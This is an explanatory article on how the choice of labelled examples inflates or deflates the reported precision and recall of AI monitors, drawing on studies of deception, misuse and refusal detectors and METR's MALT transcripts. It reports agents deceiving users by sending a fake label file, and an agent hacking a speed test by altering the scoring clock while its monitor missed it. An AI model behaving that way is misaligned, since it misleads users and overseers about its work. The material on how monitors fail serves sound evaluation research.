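# How the choice of labelled examples distorts the reported accuracy of AI monitors

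## What precision and recall measure, and why monitors are rarely tested on random samples

An AI monitor is a system that reads an AI model's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or activations and flags some of them. A flag may block a response, interrupt an agent mid-task, or send a transcript to a human reviewer. Some monitors are language models prompted with a description of the behaviour to look for. Others, called probes, are small classifiers that read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). AI companies run monitors because their models handle far more traffic than staff could read.

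Precision and recall are the usual measures of a monitor's quality. Precision is the share of flagged cases that show the behaviour the monitor looks for. Recall is the share of cases showing that behaviour that the monitor flags. To calculate either, someone has to label a set of example cases correctly and compare the monitor's output with the labels. The result depends heavily on which cases are in the set. The same monitor can have a precision of 50% on a month of real traffic and 99.8% on a test set in which half the cases show the behaviour.

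### Refusal, deception and misuse detectors

A refusal detector decides whether a model's response declined the user's request. The simplest kind searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared this method with a dedicated safety model from the Llama family on 50 hand-labelled responses to harmful instructions. The phrase search flagged no compliant responses as refusals, but it found only 36% of the refusals. The safety model found 84% of the refusals and wrongly flagged 12% of the compliant responses.

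Deception detectors compare what a model tells the user with what it did, or with what it reasoned beforehand. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were asked to return a cabinet ordered from Amazon and forward the email with the return label to the user's friend. The attached label was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another created a text file with the same filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The benchmark counts a report that materially misleads the user as deception, but not an honest report of failure. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports 81% precision and 84% recall for a deception monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before answering.

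A misuse detector looks for users who want help with something harmful and for models that give it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built to detect misuse for cyberattacks. The probe reads the activations of a language model called Beam, gives every token a harm score between 0 and 1, and raises a flag when a score passes a fixed threshold. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also interrupt more innocent users, so a recall figure means little without the rate of false flags at the same threshold.

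### The four outcomes

A positive is a case that shows the behaviour the monitor looks for, whether or not the monitor flags it. All other cases are called benign, which here means only "not positive". For a refusal detector, for example, the positives are refusals. The monitor can flag or not flag either kind of case, so there are four possible outcomes.

Take an invented month of traffic with 1,000,000 conversations, 2,000 of them positives. The monitor flags 2,400 conversations, and 1,200 of those are positives.

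| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,200 (true positives) | 800 (false negatives) | 2,000 |
| Benign | 1,200 (false positives) | 996,800 (true negatives) | 998,000 |
| Total | 2,400 | 997,600 | 1,000,000 |

The basic measures are ratios of these counts:

- Precision = true positives ÷ all flagged = 1,200 ÷ 2,400 = 50%.
- Recall = true positives ÷ all positives = 1,200 ÷ 2,000 = 60%.
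- False-positive rate = false positives ÷ all benign cases = 1,200 ÷ 998,000 ≈ 0.12%.
- Base rate = all positives ÷ all cases = 2,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.2%.

These measures have different names in different fields. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI monitors, reports the miss rate, which is one minus recall, or 40% here. Medical papers call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value". They also report "specificity", which is one minus the false-positive rate.

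Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is nearly useless for judging monitors of rare behaviour. The monitor in the example gives the correct verdict on about 998,000 of a million conversations, or 99.8%, and a monitor that never flagged anything would do about as well.

A base rate of 0.2% is realistic for some behaviours and too high for others. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. The model lied about its use of tools in 206.8 of every 100,000 turns, almost exactly the rate in the example. Disallowed content about self-harm appeared in 3.7 of every 100,000. An automated grader produced these counts, so they include its errors, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

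### Why the figures belong to a population

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, define precision and recall in a way that makes the role of the population explicit. Let *x* be a case drawn at random from a population, let *y* equal 1 if the case is a positive and 0 if it is benign, and let *f(x)* equal 1 if the monitor flags it and 0 if it does not. With E for the average over the population,

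precision = E[*y f(x)*] ÷ E[*f(x)*]

recall = E[*y f(x)*] ÷ E[*y*]

Each average is taken over a particular set of cases. When those cases are a test set, the averages become the familiar ratios of counts, which describe how the monitor performs on that test set. These ratios approach the values for the target population (the cases that a figure is meant to describe, such as a month of real traffic) only if the test cases are a fair sample of it.

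It is undisputed that precision depends on the share of positives in the test set. Suppose an evaluator tests the example monitor on 2,000 positives and 2,000 benign conversations, each drawn fairly. The monitor flags 1,200 of the positives, as before. At a false-positive rate of 0.12%, it also flags two or three of the benign conversations. Precision is about 99.8% on this set, against 50% in the traffic, because the set has far fewer benign conversations for each positive.

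There is more disagreement about recall and the false-positive rate. Each is computed from one class only, so the ratio of positive to benign cases does not affect the calculation. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* therefore advises treating sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable", though it concedes that they may vary with the population in practice. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* objects that the usual definition of sensitivity, the proportion of people with a disease who test positive, does not specify which people with the disease. Sensitivity can differ between a group with severe cases and a group with mild ones.

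The objection looks right for AI monitors. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of the benign traces (records of an agent's work) in a validation set. At that threshold, the probe flagged 5.44% of the benign traces in the main test set but only 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions from a separate collection, a nearly tenfold difference in the false-positive rate. On the 998,000 benign conversations in the million-conversation example, the higher rate would produce about 54,300 false flags and the lower rate about 5,600.

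The probe's recall also fell, from 93.1% on harmful passages in the test traces to 78.7% on 1,000 isolated harmful requests from another benchmark. Counting requests instead of passages is unlikely to explain the drop, because within its own test set the probe did better on users' requests than on the model's harmful assistance.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found a related problem with a lie-detection probe. Its false-positive rate could rise to impractical levels when its training data did not match the data they then used it on.

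OpenAI's deception monitor had 81% precision and 84% recall on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. On conversations representative of production traffic, it flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older model o3 and about 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. If the monitor's recall and false-positive rate were the same for both models, deception would have to be rarer in gpt-5-thinking's responses, and a larger share of the flags on those responses would be false. The monitor's precision then could not be 81% on both models, and it might not be 81% on either.

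### What a random sample costs

Labelling a random sample of conversations from the target population would fix this, but the sample would contain few positives. In the million-conversation example, 1,000 random labels yield two positives on average, with a 13.5% chance of yielding none. With two positives, measured recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Ten thousand labels yield about 20 positives, which gives a measured recall of 60% a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way.

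Medical statisticians met this problem long ago. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, give a formula that they credit to Buderer, who published it in 1996. In the notation used here it is

N ≈ z²R(1−R) / (w²π)

where

- N is the number of randomly drawn cases to label;
- R is the recall the evaluator expects to find;
- w is the acceptable error on either side, so that w = 0.05 means "within 5 percentage points";
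- π is the base rate;
- z is a constant for the level of confidence, 1.96 for the usual 95%.

An estimate of recall R from n positives has a standard error of √(R(1−R)/n). Setting z times that error equal to the margin of error w and solving for n gives the number of positives required, n = z²R(1−R)/w². Only a fraction π of random draws are positives, so collecting n positives takes about n/π draws.

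For the example monitor, n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 369 positives. Dividing by 0.002 gives about 184,000 random labels. At one minute each that is some 3,070 hours of work, or about a year and a half for one person working full time. (The formula assumes a population much larger than the sample. If the million conversations are the entire population, a correction for sampling without replacement lowers the total to about 156,000, which is hardly a relief.)

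Rarer behaviour requires proportionally more labels. At the rate Williams and colleagues report for self-harm content, estimating the same recall with the same margin of error would take around ten million labels. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and notes that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare. A random audit of a monitor for those messages would need about 3.7 million labels.

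Recall takes more labels to estimate than accuracy or precision. Marchant and Rubinstein derive the same dependence on the base rate for recall, and show that overall accuracy does not have it because every labelled case contributes to an estimate of accuracy. Precision also needs relatively few labels, because the flagged cases are already known. Labelling about 384 randomly chosen flagged conversations would estimate the example monitor's precision to within 5 points. Most of the labelling effort for recall goes into searching 997,600 unflagged conversations for the 800 positives that the monitor missed.

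Language models can now label conversations cheaply, so the 184,000 labels need not come from people. Williams and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader across a study of about 1.3 million conversations. But the labeller must be very accurate on benign cases. If it wrongly marked one benign conversation in 500 as positive, it would create about 2,000 false positives in the million-conversation example, as many as there are real positives. The evaluator therefore has to check the labeller's accuracy as well as the monitor's.

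Most teams therefore search for positives. If an evaluator could obtain 369 positives directly and add 369 benign cases, they would need only 738 labels, about one 250th of the number in the random sample. A test set is called enriched when it has a larger share of positives, or of hard cases, than the target population. The test set of Alfano and colleagues contains 6,282 traces, of which 2,828, or 45%, include something harmful. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a dataset of 65,000 examples that pairs every deceptive response with a truthful one. Half of the 50 responses in *Beyond a Single Direction* must have been refusals, since no other split fits its reported accuracies.

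### How the search for positives distorts the figures

The selection rule is the procedure that decides which cases are labelled. It may be a random draw, a keyword search, a cut-off on the monitor's own score, or a team of people writing attacks. Each case in the target population has an inclusion probability, which is its chance of being labelled under the rule. In a random draw of 184,000 conversations from a million, every conversation has an inclusion probability of 18.4%. If an evaluator labels every conversation containing a certain word and no others, the probability is 1 for those conversations and 0 for the rest.

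A selection rule can distort measured accuracy by changing the share of positives, or by picking positives or benign cases that are unlike the rest of their class. These two distortions often occur together.

Most enriched test sets inflate precision because they contain a larger share of positives than real use does, and the difference can be enormous. Williams and colleagues say that pre-deployment tests across the industry mostly use prompts chosen to be difficult, severe or adversarial. One such set, OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, consists of production prompts that had earlier led models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses to 16.9% of the prompts on violence, while its rate for violent content in production was 13.7 per 100,000 turns. Positives would therefore be more than a thousand times as common in a monitor test using those responses as in real use. But if the positives and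 benign cases in a test set are each typical of those in real use, recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, and a short formula gives the real-use precision from those two figures and the true base rate.

Unrepresentative cases are a more serious problem, because they distort the measured recall and false-positive rate themselves. Suppose that of the 2,000 positives in the example, 1,000 are blatant and 1,000 subtle, and that the monitor catches 900 of the blatant ones and 300 of the subtle ones. True recall is still 60%. An evaluator whose search finds four blatant cases for every subtle one will measure a recall of 78%. Knowing the base rate does not correct this error, because the error does not depend on how many benign cases are in the set.

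The same thing can happen among the benign cases, where it can make a monitor look worse than it is. If most of the benign test cases come from security professionals asking about exploits, the false-positive rate will probably be higher than if they come from people debugging a web page. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark (2026)*, which took all its harmful tasks from datasets already published for safety research, cautions against treating its scores as evidence that the monitors are "ready to gate real traffic".

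Evaluators also select examples, less visibly, when they drop cases on which the labellers disagree. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) checked a refusal classifier called WildGuard against human labels on responses to 450 prompts, but its comparison with the human consensus covers only the responses on which all three annotators agreed. The responses they disagreed on included some where the model asked for clarification or gave partial help, which a classifier is likely to get wrong. Alfano and colleagues likewise excluded passages when their labelling procedure could not settle whether they were harmful. Leaving out such cases is defensible, since a case without a clear answer cannot count as right or wrong, but it probably makes the monitor look more accurate than it would be on real traffic, which includes them.

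Medical researchers use the term "spectrum effect" for the way a test's measured performance depends on which cases are selected. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test errs most often on people whose true condition is close to the cut-off, so its error rates depend on how many such people a study includes. They give the example of a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study comparing infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic, the test has a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3%. In the general population, its recall is 72% and its false-positive rate is 8%. A doctor who correctly adjusts the hospital figures for a base rate of 10% would calculate a precision of 78%, but the true precision is 50%.

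To correct that kind of error, an evaluator has to know how the cases were chosen. If the inclusion probabilities were recorded, the evaluator can use them to weight the cases so that each type counts in its proper proportion. Many selection rules leave no such record. For example, nobody knows how likely a given real attack was to resemble one that a red team wrote. If a rule could never select some kind of positive, the labelled set holds no information about the monitor's recall on that kind, and the evaluator needs new labels to measure it.

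## Test sets built from keyword and regex searches

A keyword search is the easiest way to find positives in a large log. The evaluator lists words or phrases that tend to accompany the behaviour, searches the log for them, and reads only the conversations that match. Many searches use regular expressions, or regexes, patterns that match any text of a given form. A single regex can cover "I can't help", "I cannot help" and "I can't assist".

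To turn the matches into a test set, someone reads them, keeps the conversations that show the behaviour as positives, and sets the others aside. The evaluator then adds benign cases, using either the matches that were set aside or a random sample from the rest of the log. Finally, the evaluator runs the monitor on the whole set and compares its flags with the labels.

A test set built from keyword or regex searches will usually overstate a monitor's recall, even if every label is correct. The searches find cases where the behaviour shows in the wording, and those tend to be the easiest for the monitor too. For example, a search for "hack" finds an agent that writes "I'll hack the scoring script", which most monitors would flag. The search misses an agent that makes the same change under the comment "clean up timing code", which gives the monitor less evidence.

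### Keyword hits in the million-conversation example

Suppose the search terms appear in 800 of the 2,000 positives and in 20,000 of the benign conversations.

| | Contains a search term | No search term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Positives flagged | 720 (90%) | 480 (40%) | 1,200 (60%) |
| Benign | 20,000 | 978,000 | 998,000 |
| Benign flagged | 800 (4%) | 400 (0.04%) | 1,200 (0.12%) |

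Searching first reduces the labelling needed because one in 26 matches is a positive, compared with one in 500 conversations overall. Collecting 369 positives therefore takes about 9,600 labels instead of 184,000.

An evaluator who labels all 20,800 matches measures a recall of 720 ÷ 800 = 90%, when the true figure is 60%. The measured precision is 720 ÷ 1,520 = 47%, which is close to the true 50% only by coincidence. Positives are 19 times as common among the matches as in the traffic, which raises precision. The false-positive rate is 33 times as high among the matches, because benign conversations that contain a search term look more suspicious, and this lowers precision.

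If the evaluator instead pairs the 800 keyword positives with 800 random benign conversations, the monitor flags 720 of the positives and about one of the benign conversations. Recall is again 90%, and precision is now 99.9%.

The size of the error in recall follows from three quantities. Let *s* be the share of positives that contain a search term, R₁ the monitor's recall on those, and R₀ its recall on the others. True recall is *s*R₁ + (1 − *s*)R₀, so

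measured recall − true recall = (1 − *s*)(R₁ − R₀)

which here is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 30 percentage points. An evaluator who labels only matches learns R₁ and nothing about the other two. Even if they somehow knew that *s* was 40%, true recall could lie anywhere between 36% and 96%. Labelling more matches would only give a more precise estimate of the 90%.

### MALT

Test sets often combine keyword search with other methods. In October 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. METR built it to test how well its monitors detect reward hacking, where a model exploits a task instead of doing it as intended, and sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose.

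METR looked for natural reward hacks, meaning those in runs where nobody had told the model to misbehave. It checked for anomalous scores, searched for words such as "cheating", "exploit", "hack" and "patch", and had a model help classify transcripts. Reviewers read each case before including it, and the process produced 103 cases. The other natural cases are 32 runs in which a model gave up with ample resources left, 15 in which it reasoned about elements of the task, and 34 of miscellaneous behaviour. METR also looked for other natural sandbagging and found none, so most of the positives, 1,505 runs, were made by prompting a model to sabotage, refuse or otherwise underperform.

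Reviewers confirmed 1,014 runs as benign. Another 8,229 unreviewed runs are presumed benign, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. That would be about 490 runs, well over twice the number of natural positives that the searches found. METR excluded the unreviewed runs when it scored its monitors.

The monitors were language models that METR prompted to score transcripts from 0 to 10. The best reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random benign run; guessing gives 0.5.) With the threshold set to flag 5% of benign runs, the best monitors had a recall of 87% for reward hacking and 78% for sandbagging. With about 103 positives, sampling error alone makes the 87% uncertain by 6 or 7 points in either direction.

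METR also warns that the frequency of positives in MALT does not meaningfully measure the base rate, partly because some tasks are more likely than others to produce anomalous scores. It adds that accuracy on MALT may overestimate true performance, because the natural cases are few and lack diversity and the prompted ones are often obvious. In its own evaluations, METR used other methods to find a few obvious reward hacks that its monitors had missed. In one, an agent asked to make some code run faster altered the clock that the scoring script read, so that time appeared to pass a thousand times more slowly. The monitor gave the run a score of 0, and its written explanation stated that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

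MALT probably has less keyword bias than a set built from word searches alone, because METR also searched for anomalous scores, which reveal a hack whatever words the agent used. Score searches, however, are biased towards hacks that worked. METR gives a single count for all its search methods, so readers can't compare the monitors' recall on hacks found by keyword with their recall on the rest.

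MALT is hard compared with other public test sets. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took 286 hacking runs from MALT, matched them with 286 clean ones, and tested language models as detectors on these and five other sources. The four strongest models with full coverage were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, another set of long coding transcripts, than on the remaining sources. This is somewhat reassuring, but the remaining sources include short tasks whose prompts invite cheating. At least 149 of the 286 hacking runs from MALT must also have been prompted, since METR found only 103 natural reward hacks and 34 miscellaneous natural cases.

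### What happens to the cases a search leaves out

*Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) gives an example of how hard it is to predict what a search will miss. News coverage that uses the phrase "birth control" leans heavily towards Catholic perspectives. Yet someone searching for news about contraception would choose that phrase because it seems precise, and reject "the pill" as too ambiguous.

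Their experiments concern training sets. In one, they trained a classifier to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.3% of a corpus of social media comments. To imitate a search that catches only part of the target class, they began with 50 hateful comments that all targeted Muslims, plus 50 other comments. They then labelled 1,000 more comments over ten rounds, choosing them either at random or by one of eight active-learning strategies, in which the partly trained classifier helps pick the next comments to label.

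The final classifier's recall on hate speech against the religions missing from the starting set varied widely with the labelling strategy. It was 17% with random labelling, 2% when the strategy picked the comments the classifier was least sure about, and 55% when it picked those least like the comments already labelled. The second task was to find news articles about world affairs or sport, with no sport in the starting set. All eight strategies recovered 86–91% of the sports articles, compared with 56% for random labelling.

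*A Cost-Effective LLM-based Approach to Identify Wildlife Trafficking in Online Marketplaces* (2025) reports a similar problem with real advertisements. Selecting ads by keyword can provide more positive examples for training, but classifiers trained on those ads had low recall.

A biased search distorts reported accuracy more directly when it supplies the test set. Silcock and Löwe could see these gaps because their test set covered every religion and recorded which one each comment targeted. With random labelling, the classifier found 49% of the test comments against Muslims and 17% of the others, or about 31% overall. If they had built the test set with the same biased search, it would have held only comments against Muslims, and measured recall would have been 49%. When one search supplies both the training and test sets, the monitor learns the cases that search finds, and the evaluator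 checks it only on those cases.

The news task is a counterexample. All eight strategies produced classifiers with higher recall on sport, which the starting set left out, than on world affairs, so a test set without sport would have understated their recall. Keyword selection inflates measured recall only when the monitor does better on cases that match the keywords, which is likely for most AI monitors.

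### Refusal detectors based on stock phrases

Many researchers detect refusals by phrase matching alone. Such a detector's recall is the share of refusals that contain a listed phrase, which is *s* in the formula above. Studies that check phrase lists against careful labels therefore show how much of a class a keyword search can find.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 refusal phrases against the consensus of two annotators on 200 responses from 32 models. Of the responses the list flagged, 93.0% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, a recall of 56.4%. Most of the missed refusals were worded indirectly. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) studied how strongly one must amplify a feature inside a model before the model refuses more often. Their keyword classifier had almost the same recall, 57.5%. Because it undercounted soft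 refusals, they expect that they overestimated the amplification needed.

Recall can be far lower on ordinary text than on a test set built from keyword searches. In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) had a language model label all 4.2 million responses in OpenOrca, a corpus for training chat models. Against these labels, a widely used list of thirteen phrases had a recall of 6.3% for responses that failed to do what the user asked. Its precision was 12.6%, since phrases such as "I cannot" often occur in normal answers. Against human labels on a sample of 450 responses, its recall was 4.1%.

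Those figures overstate the list's weakness as a refusal detector. Glass and Miron count every response that withholds the requested content, including a statement that a passage does not contain the answer to a question. The list was a tool for scoring jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules) and targets a narrower class of responses. The model's labels are also incomplete. Human annotators found four failures among 150 responses that the model had passed unanimously. At that rate across the corpus, the labels would have a recall of about 30%, though Glass and Miron consider four cases too few to rely on.

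A broader list of search patterns misses fewer refusals but produces more false matches. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) included warnings such as "potentially harmful" among their patterns, though a model may give such a warning and still help. Three of them labelled 200 responses by hand. The patterns flagged 50% of the responses as refusals, the majority of the labellers marked 35%, and the two methods agreed on 80%. These figures imply that the patterns caught 65 refusals, missed 5 and wrongly flagged 35 other responses, which gives a recall of 93% and a precision of 65%.

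Even that recall may be a result of how the examples were chosen. Campbell and colleagues describe the 200 responses as randomly sampled, but the patterns flagged 100 of them, compared with only 12.2% of the 2,390 conversations in the study. A random sample of 200 would have contained about 24 flagged responses. If they drew half the sample from flagged responses and half from unflagged ones, the five missed refusals represent about 105 in the full data, compared with about 189 that the patterns caught. Recall would then be 64%.

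Phrase matching works better where refusals are formulaic. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports 90.0% agreement between phrase matching and the human consensus on responses to XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. Agreement was 96.3% for the WildGuard classifier. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) argues that phrase matching is suitable for XSTest because earlier work had validated it against human annotation and it is easier to reproduce than a proprietary judge model. But the paper acknowledges that the method depends on template-like phrasing, which base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) do not reliably produce. For one base model, phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 0.4%, while a safety classifier gave 3.2%.

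A keyword list can miss a phrase because of punctuation alone. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) studied how bias audits handle refusals. In one of its datasets, a Llama model refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. Twenty of those refusals, all to prompts about North Koreans, spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which the original pattern did not match. Without a correction, the ratio would have been 1.15. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) corrected the same character in 134 records from OpenAI's o3.

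### When one list both labels and detects

Kashif and colleagues read all 67 matches in their other dataset and confirmed 63 as refusals, a precision of 94%. Reading only the matches cannot measure recall, and they state that they did not estimate it from a random sample. They searched the unflagged responses for other refusal phrasings and found no further refusals. This check is useful, but it only finds phrasings that someone thought to look for.

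An evaluation becomes circular when the evaluator uses the same list to label the examples and to detect the behaviour. If matches to the 31-phrase list from *A Blind Spot in Alignment* serve as the labels, a detector that uses the same list has 100% precision and 100% recall, however many refusals it misses. Correcting the false matches in the labels by hand lowers the measured precision to its true value of 93%. Measured recall stays at 100%, because the 41 missed refusals are still labelled "not a refusal".

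A better detector would score worse against these labels. One that flagged all 94 true refusals and nothing else would have a measured precision of only 56%, because the labels would count 41 of its correct flags as false positives. Its measured recall would be 93%, because it would not flag the list's four false matches. These figures are the list's own precision and recall, swapped.

The circularity is harder to notice when it is indirect. For example, a developer might train a probe on responses labelled with a phrase list, and an evaluator might then test it on new responses labelled with the same list. A high score would still show only that the probe has learned to reproduce the list's labels.

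### Signs of a keyword-built test set

The most direct check is to remove the keyword hits and measure recall again. In the million-conversation example, recall falls from 90% to 40%. If every positive in the test set contains a search term, the evaluator first has to find others without relying on wording, such as through anomalous scores, user reports or a random audit.

Testing the search itself as a monitor also helps. On the set of 800 keyword positives and 800 random benign conversations, the search flags every positive and about 16 benign cases, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 98%. On the full traffic, its recall is 40% and its precision 3.8%. If a word list does as well as the monitor on a test set, the monitor's high score there is no evidence that it does more than recognise words.

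The benign cases need checking too, because if few of them contain a search term, a monitor that reacts only to those terms will seem to raise very few false alarms.

If the behaviour is common enough, an evaluator can compare the keyword set with a random sample. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) compared a set of research papers found by keyword with a random sample of 3,000 papers from the same venues and years. The two sets differed significantly in composition, but not in one consistent direction, so no simple adjustment would have made the keyword set representative.

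When the behaviour is rare, an evaluator can read fewer conversations by checking the monitor's own flags instead of a random sample. In the example, 480 of the 1,200 positives among the flagged conversations (40%) contain no search term, which an evaluator would discover after reading a few hundred flags. The search actually misses 60% of all positives. The flags give a lower figure because the monitor, like the search, is worse at finding positives without the terms.

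## Test sets chosen by the monitor's own scores

Most monitors give every conversation a score and compare it with a threshold. Because these scores already exist, teams often use them to decide what to label. They may label cases that score close to the threshold in order to improve the monitor, or they may review only the cases it flags.

Either habit leaves the team with labels that seem ready to use as a test set. A monitor usually looks worse than it is when tested on cases near its threshold, and its recall looks perfect when the test set contains only cases it flagged.

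### Labels left over from active learning

Active learning trains a classifier with fewer labels than random sampling would need. The developer trains a first version on the available labelled cases and runs it on a large unlabelled pool. The developer then uses a selection strategy to choose the cases whose labels should improve the classifier most, people label them, and the developer retrains the classifier on the larger labelled set. These steps repeat until the labelling budget runs out. The best-known strategy, uncertainty sampling, selects the cases whose scores are closest to the threshold where the classifier's verdict changes.

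*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI repeatedly chose examples to label for its moderation classifier, which detects sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. OpenAI scored a large random sample of production traffic with the latest version of the classifier, then chose cases to label in three ways: at random, from those that scored above a threshold in some category, and from those that scored closest to 0.5.

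In a three-round experiment, researchers used a monitor to score 500,000 production samples per round and labelled about 2,000. About 40% of the samples chosen using the monitor's scores contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of random samples. For hateful content involving threats, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%.

After a few rounds like these, a team has thousands of labels and may set some aside for testing. But uncertainty sampling has left out the easy cases, whose scores are far from the threshold. Suppose the team in the million-conversation example labels 5,000 conversations with scores near the threshold.

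| | In the band | Outside the band | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Positives flagged | 250 (50%) | 950 (63%) | 1,200 (60%) |
| Benign | 4,500 | 993,500 | 998,000 |
| Benign flagged | 750 (16.7%) | 450 (0.05%) | 1,200 (0.12%) |
| Precision | 25% | 68% | 50% |

On the band, the monitor has a precision of 25% and a recall of 50%, when the true figures are 50% and 60%. The false-positive rate on the band is about 140 times the true rate, because nearly all the benign conversations in the traffic score far below the threshold and so are left out of the band. The higher false-positive rate lowers precision by more than the band's larger share of positives (10%) raises it.

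The formula for keyword searches also gives the error in recall here. The band holds a quarter of the positives, so the error is 0.75 × (50% − 63.3%), or −10 percentage points.

Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the effect with simulated data in *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*. Their cases had a single feature, which followed a bell curve centred on −1.5 for one class and 1.5 for the other, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible classifier puts the boundary at 0 and is right 93% of the time. But it is right on only 57% of cases that are 0.1 from the boundary, and on 99% of cases that are 1.5 from it.

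Kottke and colleagues drew 30 labelled cases at a chosen distance from the boundary and estimated accuracy from those cases alone. The estimates were much too low when the cases were near the boundary and tended to be too high when they were far from it.

*Active Risk Estimation* (Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues, 2010) warns that estimates from held-out training examples are severely biased after active learning. *Active Testing* (2021) calls the bias from selection "far more harmful for testing than it is for training". A classifier can learn a good boundary from unbalanced cases, but measured recall is an average over the cases in the test set, so an unbalanced selection can bias it directly.

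Weighting cannot correct the estimate in the example, because the rule always selects the 5,000 conversations with scores closest to the threshold, so every other conversation has zero probability of inclusion.

A team that mixes random cases into its active learning, as Markov and colleagues did, could test on the random cases alone if it recorded which ones they were. But even the random cases may not reflect real traffic if the team resamples them. Markov and colleagues resampled their chosen samples to increase diversity, with weights proportional to the square root of the sample count. If they counted samples by kind of traffic, a kind 100 times as common as another would supply only about ten times as many labels.

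The classifier was tested on a separate set of about 5,500 production samples. This avoids the leftover labels, but rare categories are still a problem. Self-harm cases made up 0.09% of random samples, so a random set of that size would contain about five.

### When the error runs the other way

A test set of examples scored near the threshold understates recall only if the monitor catches a larger share of the positives elsewhere. It may catch a smaller share, because some positives look so harmless that the monitor scores them close to zero, and uncertainty sampling almost never picks these.

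A second monitor could perform exactly like the first inside the band but flag only 350 of the 1,500 positives outside it. Its true recall would be (250 + 350) ÷ 2,000 = 30%. Recall measured in the band would still be 50%, so the test set would now overstate recall by 20 points. A team with labels from the band alone could not tell the two monitors apart, although one catches twice as many positives as the other. The test set can also overstate precision for a similar reason, if the monitor confidently flags many benign cases of a particular kind.

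Confident misses are common enough to matter. METR's monitor gave a score of 0 to the run in which the agent altered the scoring script's clock, so a search near any sensible threshold would have missed it. Sawade and colleagues tested a naive Bayes classifier, a simple type of model that tends to be overconfident, and it made several mistakes with extreme confidence. Their method for choosing test cases favours uncertain ones, so it rarely selected these mistakes. Although the method weights the cases to correct for selection, its estimates for this classifier were less accurate than estimates from random samples.

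In Silcock and Löwe's hate-speech experiment, such gaps persisted through the rounds of labelling. The only hateful comments the classifier started with were about Muslims. Comments against other religions made up 64% of the hateful comments in the pool, but 39% of the 69 hateful comments that uncertainty sampling selected. Silcock and Löwe explain that the classifier gave many of these comments a confident "not hateful" label, so uncertainty sampling did not select them. A test set held out from the selected comments would have contained too few of the hateful comments that the classifier was worst at finding.

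An evaluator can look for confident misses by labelling some cases that score far below the threshold. In the example, 550 of the monitor's 800 misses are outside the band, spread among nearly a million conversations, so a small check would probably find none of them. Finding even one or two in a few thousand labels would be a bad sign.

### Reviewing only the flagged cases

Many teams read only what the monitor flags, because someone has to deal with the flags anyway. If reviewers read all 2,400 flags in the example, or a random sample of them, they get the correct precision of 50%.

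The sample has to be random. A busy team may start with the highest-scoring flags and never reach the rest. If it reviews only the 1,400 flags outside the band, it will measure a precision of 68%.

When reviewers label only the examples that the monitor flagged, they find none of the positives it missed, so measured recall is always 100%. A monitor that caught only three of 2,000 positives would still get 100%.

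Teams sometimes add misses they learn about in other ways. Suppose users report 50 positives that the monitor did not flag. Measured recall is now 1,200 ÷ 1,250 = 96%, which looks more credible than 100% but is almost as wrong, because the calculation includes every catch but only one in 16 of the misses. Each further miss found lowers the figure, so 96% is best read as an upper limit on recall.

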